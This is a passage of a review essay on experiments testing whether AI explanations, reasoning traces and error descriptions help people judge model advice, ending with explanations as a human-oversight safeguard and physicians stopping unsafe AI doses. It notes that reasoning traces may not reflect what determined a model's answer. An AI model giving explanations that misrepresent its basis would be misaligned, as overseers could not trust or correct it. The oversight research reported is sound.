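This result is similar to the older results with highlights and rules. However, GPT-4o had only the facts about each person that participants could also see, such as a student's absences and study time. It could explain how to weigh those facts but could give people little new information to check.

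### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A medical experiment gives a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

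- a plain diagnosis, with little or no explanation;
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification;
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (top of the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no help | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
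| Followed a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

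The last row supports that conclusion only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the reasoning, perhaps because five options made the list look complete. But those who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis.

Some of the 7.2-point gain must have another source, likely the model's accuracy. GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. If radiologists would otherwise have missed that case, following the model on it about 90% of the time would add 4.5 points to their accuracy.

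Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the model's accuracy in two ways, with different results. In a regression that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant advantage, and the ranked list scored slightly higher than the reasoning (95.8% compared with 94.0%). They point out that this restriction removes the cases where help could have mattered most.

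Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. This suggests that they weren't checking each step. They may have looked mainly at whether the diagnosis fitted the scan.

The experiment gives good reason to think that format matters and that more text isn't automatically better, since the ranked lists were slightly longer than the reasoning. It doesn't show complementary performance, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

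### Reading the explanation or the evidence

To help someone check a factual claim, a designer can show them a model's explanation or the documents it drew on. Si and colleagues compared the two, using explanations from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Eighty crowd workers, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 difficult claims. The explanations included the model's verdict, which was right 78% of the time.

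| Shown with the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | n/a |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims as accurately overall as people who read passages, and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Si and colleagues rightly describe this as over-reliance, though people who read explanations could also somewhat distinguish ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. Their answers matched ChatGPT's on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong, a gap of 22 points. With no help, people's answers matched on 61% and 51%, a gap of 10 points that was purely coincidental. People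 who read the passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict either, but their answers matched it on 79% and 46%, a gap of 33 points.

This is early evidence from small groups. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations added.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger test, in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Its responses came from real systems, and the researchers varied whether each response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

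*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that experiment opened the links only 22–28% of the time. The researchers suspect that the links helped mainly by looking credible. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but credible-looking links should also have made wrong answers more convincing. The fall in over-reliance seems more likely to have come from the minority who clicked.

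Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and stated certainty. They made the evidence easier to reach by providing two documents with each claim that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

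| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

With either explanation, participants followed the model's verdicts about as often as without one, and distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones about as well. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations didn't increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, which almost everyone looked at. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group had the evidence. Participants may also have been more willing to reject a verdict because they could do so without calling it false.

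People with explanations were less likely to open all the documents and did about as well as people without them. This saves a busy fact-checker time, but it would be a problem if an explanation misreported a document the reader didn't open. The study, also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found some sign that people guarded against this. Participants used the evidence when explanations seemed insufficient or flawed, and some said logical fallacies made them distrust the verdict. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

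These comments show that some participants read critically, but not how common this was. If participants had often spotted fallacies, the groups with explanations should have used wrong verdicts less, but there was no measurable reduction. The researchers had hidden where the documents came from, and some participants judged the evidence by appearances, taking statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

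### What people notice in an explanation

Readers do seem to take account of contradictions in an explanation. Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues found that people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with no explanation. We would expect this pattern if people use explanations to check a model, and it never appeared in earlier experiments with random heatmaps.

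The contradictions occurred naturally rather than being inserted at random, and only three explanations had them, so the questions themselves may have made people suspicious. The result also helps only when a wrong answer comes with a visible contradiction, and nine of the 12 wrong answers didn't.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied which features people respond to when they choose between AI answers. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. On the relevant questions, a team agreed on an initial answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer.

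With this help, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% on their own first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and a team that always picked the better of its two AI answers would have scored 77.6%. Teams kept 98% of their correct first answers. They also got better at choosing between AI systems that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

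The researchers then measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the team chose it.

- **Whether the answer was right:** the best predictors were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accurate) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). A language model had rated both.
- **Whether the team chose it:** the strong predictors included quotations (70%), similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and shared words (63%).

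So teams seem to have relied on signs that are quick to see, while the features that best indicated a right answer take more effort to judge. Whether the explanation cited evidence, such as a specific clue in the question, was among the best predictors of both a team's reliance on the AI and a right answer. In one match, a team dropped an answer it shared with one AI because it trusted the other AI's citation more, and the new answer was right. Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited clues.

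These are correlations, and questions with an obvious clue may be easier for the AI both to answer correctly and to cite evidence on. The tournament also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the teams' success. A researcher who watched the recordings and noted why teams revised their answers attributed only 4.4% of decisions to explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between AIs and 35.0% to the players' own knowledge. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as a team, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

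### Showing people the reasoning trace

Some language models write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers have found that traces don't always reflect what determined the answer, and that a correct answer can follow a faulty trace. A trace may therefore not be a better explanation than a rationale written after the answer, even though the model writes the trace first.

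Reasoning traces are also hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of trace. Raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1 averaged 3.46 for how well people understood the reasoning. Summaries, explanations written afterward and traces verified as correct averaged between 4.27 and 4.56. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the raw trace.

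Showing people an AI's reasoning affects their decisions. In one part of the experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had an important piece of information and knew that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The reasoning couldn't have taken their information into account, so it gave them no good reason to set it aside. When participants had no such information, they agreed 88.7% of the time without reasoning and at most 2 points more often with it.

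*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't verify themselves. The researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates and divided them into five groups of 25. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

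| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer + reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer + summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer + argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer + arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

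Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But their figures support traces more than this conclusion suggests. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told the two apart as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% in the group that saw traces.

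All of these results are uncertain because each group had only 25 people. If we treat every judgment as independent, the 15-point gain in discrimination with traces could be off by about 19 points either way, and the gain with two-sided arguments is just as uncertain. The results don't justify dismissing traces, and the experiment is worth repeating with more people.

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they rated its trace helpful, but only 36% of the time when they didn't. The published percentages imply that the answer was right in 55% of the first set of cases and 44% of the second. A trace that seemed unhelpful was therefore a real but weak sign that the answer was wrong, and people's decisions tracked it far more closely than was justified. People may also have rated a trace more generously because they had already accepted its answer.

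In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced errors into a model's reasoning and showed it to people. Participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who trusted it more noticed fewer errors. Participants were especially poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill them in.

Two-sided arguments may help by supplying objections that readers miss. In Palod and colleagues' study, they were the only format that seemed to lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points. Readers also accepted fewer right answers with them than with traces, but the format is still useful where a wrong answer does more harm than a delay. In 2023, Si and colleagues found that arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance compared with ChatGPT's one-sided explanation, but people who read both arguments were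 no more accurate than those who read Wikipedia passages.

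## Why predictions outweigh explanations, and what changes this

In most experiments so far, predictions improved people's decisions far more than explanations did. When explanations changed decisions, they mostly made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right. Researchers have proposed four main reasons. People may find checking the model's answer too much work. They may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. The explanation may give them no way to check the answer. Or it may tell them only things they already know or don't know how to use. All four could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies.

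### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong advice have often chosen not to check it, perhaps without noticing. Checking takes time and concentration and helps only if the model is wrong, while following the model takes almost no effort. Many explanations also take about as much work to check as doing the task would. If this is right, an explanation will reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task.

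Five studies tested this with 731 crowd workers, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was a highlighted route from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no measurable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but it greatly reduced over-reliance on large ones. The published estimate appears to be on a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 5.7 times as high without the route (95% interval 2.4 to 16). For example, if 60% of people would accept a wrong answer without the route, about 21% would accept it with the route.

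Another group saw the same route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. Both formats described the same path, so the difference probably came from how hard each was to check. But the researchers recruited the written-directions group later, so they didn't randomly assign people to the two formats.

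Making errors more obvious reduced over-reliance further. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation, and they gave up more for highlighted routes than for written explanations.

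A small calculation shows how these results fit together. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 80% of the time earns 40 cents per maze on average. Suppose she could solve a large maze herself without mistakes, but would give up 20 cents to avoid the effort. Solving it herself is then worth only 30 cents to her, so she does better by following the AI.

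Now suppose the AI highlights its route, and tracing it takes effort she values at 3 cents. She has to solve the maze herself only if the route hits a wall, which happens one time in five. Her average return is 50 − 3 − 0.2 × 20 = 43 cents, so checking becomes the best choice.

| Average return in cents | Follow the AI | Solve the maze alone | Check the route first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, no route | 40 | 30 | n/a |
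| Large maze, highlighted route | 40 | 30 | 43 |
| Large maze, written route (15 cents to check) | 40 | 30 | 31 |
| Small maze, highlighted route (2 cents to check or to solve) | 40 | 48 | 47.6 |
| Large maze, highlighted route, reward of 1 cent | 0.8 | −19 | −6 |

The costs are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the studies. People don't need the route on a small maze because solving it is easy, but on a large one they need a route they can check quickly. The calculation also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate model. If the AI were right 95% of the time, following it would return 47.5 cents, while checking the highlighted route would return only 46.

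Accepting an AI's wrong answer isn't always bad judgment. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she should follow the AI, even though researchers would count this as over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

Money can't fully explain whether people check the AI's route. Workers in the first three studies earned no bonus for right answers, so by this calculation they should never have checked a route on a large maze. But the highlighted route still reduced over-reliance, perhaps because people enjoyed the mazes or wanted to get them right.

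A more serious objection is that the account can explain almost any result after the fact. Nobody measured the effort of checking separately, so whenever an explanation fails to help, one can say it didn't save enough work. For instance, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's explanations failed on product reviews because the task was too easy and on LSAT questions because the explanations were too complicated.

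Before the mazes, they ran two preregistered studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the explanation highlighted the model's answer in the text. They saw no large effect, so they stopped early. They think even the longer passages were too easy to skim, and some participants described skimming them. That is plausible, but the support for the account still comes from a task they chose after another had failed. The maze explanations were also ideal, since every wrong answer had a visible fault in its route.

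### When an explanation looks like competence

People may also accept wrong advice because they never consider the explanation in detail. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from the theory that people make most decisions quickly, using rules of thumb, and think carefully only when something prompts them to. They suspect that people form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of analysing each explanation. If so, the mere presence of an explanation could make the AI look competent, which would fit the effect of Lai and Tan's random heatmaps.

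If so, making people think before they see the advice should reduce over-reliance. In the experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste.

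Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three "cognitive forcing" designs were meant to interrupt quick judgments. One required people to give their own answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
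|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but didn't measurably improve overall accuracy. These averages imply that people also followed right advice slightly less often, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice would then have grown from about 8 points to 19, a bigger improvement than most explanations produced in earlier experiments.

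Some of that improvement may have come from people who never saw the advice. In the design with a button, someone who didn't click could agree with the AI only by coincidence, which is more likely when the AI is right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but the designs may still have worked in different ways. Even with forcing, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

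The benefit was also smaller for the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right complete answer 3% of the time without forcing designs and 9% with them. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking gained the most, from 2% to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This finding rests mainly on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. In a direct comparison of the two types of design, the ratings for trust (3.9 and 3.7 out of 5) and for wanting to use the system often (3.8 and 3.6) didn't differ significantly, though people found the forcing designs more complex. The forcing designs were somewhat unpopular, but there is no sign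 in these ratings that people would refuse to use them.

The experiment gives good evidence that people think too little about advice when it appears immediately. It gives weaker evidence about whether explanations make that worse, because no group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. The maze studies count against the idea that any explanation inspires trust. An exploratory analysis found that written directions didn't raise over-reliance above the level with no explanation. They should have raised it if the mere presence of an explanation made the AI look competent.

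Effort could also explain why forcing works. Following an AI saves little time if its answer takes 30 seconds to arrive, and a person who has already given an answer has put in most of the effort. The experiment can't separate the role of effort from a change in how carefully people think.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person check whether the answer is right. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

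When an AI draws a route through a maze, a person can check it by tracing the line. If the line goes from the entrance to the exit without crossing a wall, the route works. She doesn't need to know how the AI found it, or whether the AI is generally reliable. Tracing the route may also take much less time than finding it.

A word heatmap doesn't work like this. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that praises the special effects and theme but ends by calling the film terrible. A model wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The heatmap may accurately show what influenced the model, and the highlighted words do sound positive. To find out that the label is wrong, the reader has to read the rest of the review and judge it herself, which was the original task.

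Highlighting can still be a good explanation for other tasks. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the model answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence saying so in a source she trusts. The format is the same as in the film review, but here the highlighted text contains enough evidence to check the answer.

People can sometimes spot a bad answer from an explanation of the model's reasoning, for example if a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. The reasoning behind a wrong answer often looks sensible, as with the film review. And flawed reasoning may still lead to the right answer, so a person who notices the flaw has to solve the problem from scratch to check the answer.

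They support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier research. In 24 of these, they judged that the explanation didn't let people check the answer. People with the model did better than both people alone and the model alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so when shown just the prediction and its confidence. In the other five results, which included the mazes and two sets of factual questions, people could check the answer, and people with the model did better than either alone.

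The split is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. The five successful tasks also differed from the others in many ways. Several had answers that people could look up or trace, while many of the unsuccessful ones asked people to forecast something, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. No explanation could let people verify a forecast at the time of the decision. The split in the table may therefore be due as much to the tasks as to the explanations.

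Two recent results fit the theory. Written explanations helped students with LSAT questions but not with visual puzzles, and evidence cards with directions on where to look on an X-ray made clinicians check it more. Neither experiment varied how easily people could verify an answer while keeping everything else the same.

Even the maze route can only confirm that an exit can be reached. If the route is bad, there might still be another way through. Fok and Weld consider a variation in which the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. A route to the AI's choice shows that the exit can be reached but not that the others are further away. They predict that this explanation wouldn't produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would. If they are right, an explanation sometimes has to cover the answers the model rejected.

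### What an explanation adds for an ideal reasoner

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let people check the model's answer. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong on a certain kind of case may help people decide when to trust their own judgment. Guo and colleagues propose measuring both how much an explanation could improve decisions and how much it actually does.

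Their starting point is an ideal reasoner, who knows how often every combination of information goes with each right answer. Let V be the information in front of her, s the unknown truth and a the action she takes. A score u(a, s) says how good the action is, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each v that she might see, she picks the action with the highest expected score. Averaged over all cases, she achieves:

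R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

Now let X be the case, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation. If a program computes Z from X and Ŷ, anyone who has X and Ŷ could in principle compute Z herself. Seeing it doesn't change her beliefs about the truth, so her best action stays the same:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The same argument applies to the prediction. An ideal reasoner who can see everything the model used could work out the prediction herself, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). Predictions are therefore as redundant for her as explanations, and the theorem alone can't explain why real people benefit more from predictions.

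Predictions probably outweigh explanations because real people can't do the calculation themselves. Someone with perfect arithmetic would learn nothing from the total printed on a long shopping receipt, or from a subtotal for each type of food. Most people still find the total useful because it answers their question without the work of adding. The subtotals help only if they know what to do with them. A prediction is like the total, since it already has the form of a decision, and a feature attribution is like the subtotals.

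Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe one kind of limited reasoner as someone who sees a blurred version of the case. For example, she might overlook a tiny lesion in a photograph of the retina. An explanation that points to the lesion adds no information beyond what is in the photograph, but it helps her use that information.

This suggests asking, before running an experiment, whether an explanation contains information people aren't already using. The researchers did this for Lai and Tan's hotel reviews and for Bansal's product reviews. On hotel reviews, the decisions people made without explanations captured only about 20% of the value that an ideal reasoner could get from the text, so there was plenty of room for improvement. On product reviews, most explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already reflected. People can tell whether a beer review is positive without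 help, which would explain why highlighting the positive words didn't improve their accuracy.

The measured effects fit this theory. Explanations clearly raised accuracy on hotel reviews, while on product reviews their effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. But random highlights, which contain no information about whether a review is fake, produced most of the heatmap's gain on hotel reviews, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that people used the information in an explanation. The theory is still useful for identifying tasks where explanations can't help much.

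The ideal score is also hard to calculate for text and images. No two reviews are identical, so a naive calculation would let the ideal reasoner memorise the right answer to each one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar cases, so their percentages depend partly on how they form the groups.

Researchers have started using the same approach to design explanations. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests drawing people's attention to information that the model's predictions already reflect but people's decisions don't. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) argues for valuing information by what it reveals about the right answer, not just about the model's prediction. It presents an explanation method, ILIV-SHAP, but leaves tests in real workplaces to future work.

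#### Prior knowledge

Even a well-chosen highlight is useless to someone who doesn't know what it means. Chen and colleagues, whose framework Fok and Weld summarised in 2023, call the necessary background knowledge "intuition". For example, to use a heatmap of a prostate scan, a person has to know where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. She could then notice that the model is relying on the wrong part of the scan, and she might also learn something new from a pattern the model has found.

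This fits the hotel review study well. Workers who saw "Chicago" highlighted had no reason to connect it with lying, so they couldn't tell a sensible highlight from a silly one. But background knowledge isn't enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial presumably knew that bone density doesn't indicate pneumonia, yet heatmaps that highlighted bones helped them little. Fok and Weld accept that explanations could work through intuition, but say this hasn't produced complementary performance on most tasks.

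### How people read feature attributions

Most experiments record only what participants decide, so researchers have to guess how participants used the explanation. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud instead. The students saw facts about a case, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine, and guessed which of two labels an AI would give it. They guessed each case without an explanation and, in some sessions, guessed again with one. They saw the AI's answer only after they had finished guessing.

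Some explanations showed only how important each fact had been, and students used these scores in three ways. Some focused on the most important facts and tried to remember similar cases. Others learned from experience which label each fact supported, then added up the scores. A few learned patterns in the scores alone, such as "if this fact matters more than that one, it's the first label". These patterns are unreliable because a fact can be important for either label. Some students became confused and went back to ignoring the explanation.

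Other explanations were signed, so each bar also showed which label the fact supported. With these, every student ended up choosing the label with more support, either by adding up the bars or by looking only at the biggest ones.

This was a sensible way to guess the AI's answer, but it wouldn't help much in judging whether the answer is right. In ordinary use the prediction is already on the screen, and the bars nearly always add up to it even when it is wrong, so someone who reads signed attributions this way will find support for almost every prediction. That could explain why attributions often make people agree with a model more without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. However, the students' task encouraged this way of reading, and people who have to judge what is true may use the bars differently.

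The researchers also turned the strategies into computer models of memory. Each model stores past cases and compares the new case with the ones it can still recall. A past case gets this weight:

weight = e^(−αd) × t^(−λ)

Here d is how much the past case differs from the new one, and t is how long ago the person saw it. The numbers α and λ control how quickly the weight falls as d and t increase. If λ is 0.5, a case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. Cases that are too old get no weight. The model's chance of choosing a label is that label's share of the total weight.

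In a larger follow-up study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that these models matched people's guesses better than the standard machine-learning models they tested. They hope designers will use these models to test explanations cheaply before recruiting participants. This could help designers find displays that confuse people, but a model of how people guess an AI's answer can't yet predict whether people will catch the AI's mistakes.

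### Telling people where a model fails

Unlike the ideal reasoner, people usually don't know how reliable the model is on each kind of case, and they can rarely learn this from an explanation of one prediction. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried giving people this information directly, using "behaviour descriptions" of how the model performs on a particular group of cases. For example, people using a spam filter might be told that it wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails.

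Researchers tested behaviour descriptions with 225 crowd workers on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's predictions and 25 saw the predictions with behaviour descriptions. Everyone who saw predictions was told that the AI was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 cases, ten of which came from two groups on which the AI did badly. The descriptions appeared only with those ten.

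Behaviour descriptions could raise accuracy in two ways. People corrected some of the AI's mistakes in the cases that had a description. They also tended to rely more on the AI in the other cases, perhaps because they took the lack of a warning as a good sign. Ratings of trust and helpfulness didn't change significantly.

The benefits of describing a model's errors varied. A description adds little if people can already see that the AI is wrong, and it doesn't help if they can't work out the right answer. The second problem should matter less for fake reviews than for birds. A person who knows that a model is usually wrong about some type of review can do better just by reversing its answer, but knowing that a model often misidentifies a bird doesn't tell her which bird it is.

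This approach avoids some of the problems with explanations, because a short statement about accuracy is easy to read and people can use it without understanding the model. But the warnings can only cover failures that someone has already found. The experiment probably also overstates the benefit for everyday use, because a third of the cases came from groups that the researchers chose because the AI performed poorly on them. It also didn't test ordinary explanations, so it can't show which kind of help works better.

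### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposed a larger change in 2023. An AI would show evidence for and against each option and let the person choose, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. A doctor considering three diagnoses would see which findings support or count against each one, but not which one the AI prefers. Fok and Weld, who discuss this idea as "evaluative" explanation, say it may keep people from fixing on one answer too early.

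The proposal addresses several of the problems. People can't save effort by following a recommendation if there isn't one, and seeing evidence about every option lets them compare the options, which a one-sided argument doesn't. The main drawback is that this evidence takes longer to read than a single answer. People also lose the benefit of following a good model. On the hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance and the model was right 87% of the time, withholding the prediction would probably have lowered their accuracy.

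There is little direct evidence so far. In a 2026 study by Palod and colleagues, two-sided arguments seemed to help people reject wrong answers, but the model's answer stayed on the screen, so people could still follow it without reading either argument.

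## What the findings mean for human oversight

Regulators and developers often present explanations as a safety measure. If a model shows its reasons, the thinking goes, the person in charge can see when they are bad and step in. For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. The overseer reads the explanation.
2. The explanation reflects what the model actually based its answer on.
3. The explanation looks different when the model is wrong.
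4. The overseer recognises the difference.
5. The overseer acts on it by rejecting or correcting the answer.

A weakness at any step in this chain limits how many errors explanations can stop. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time when the steps before it had succeeded, explanations would stop only about a third of the model's errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Overseers can also catch errors without the explanation, even when one of these steps fails.

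### How well each step holds up

People read explanations some of the time, but the timing and eye-tracking studies suggest that some people skim them, skip them or never notice them.

Whether an explanation shows what the model based its prediction on depends on the method. A linear classifier's word weights do, but a language model's rationale may not. Researchers can check heatmaps with a randomisation test, scrambling the numbers a network has learned to see whether the heatmap changes. If it barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Some popular methods fail such tests. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) used them to choose methods for their experiments in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

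An explanation can help people catch a model's errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong. This is probably the weakest step in using explanations for oversight, and the one people discuss least. Signed attributions support nearly every prediction, right or wrong, and most of the wrong answers in Kim's experiment came with consistent explanations.

Even if explanations look odd more often for wrong answers than for right ones, an odd explanation may not justify rejecting the answer. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the explanation looks odd for six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. The chance of an error is then 40% when the explanation looks odd, compared with 10% overall. But someone who reversed all 15 answers with odd explanations would fix six errors and create nine. An odd explanation is a good reason to look at the case again, but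 a second look helps only if the overseer has some other way to judge the case.

People often fail to recognise a bad explanation or treat it as a warning, as happened with the heatmaps that exposed a model's bias in Jabbour's trial. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the explanation's quality made no apparent difference.

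When people do act on an AI's explanation, they may still miss its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people judged occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. When the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, they more often overruled recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they relied on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotyped errors. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They were responding to whether the AI's reasons looked fair, but a model can give unfair advice even when its reasons look fair.

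### Physicians who stopped dangerous doses

Some overseers do catch dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what physicians decided in the sepsis simulation behind the 2024 gaze study. Thirty-eight physicians took part, including the 19 whose gaze Nagendran and colleagues analysed, so the two papers describe one experiment and are not independent evidence. The physicians chose doses before and after seeing the AI's advice, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

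| After seeing the AI's advice | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in blood-pressure drug (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

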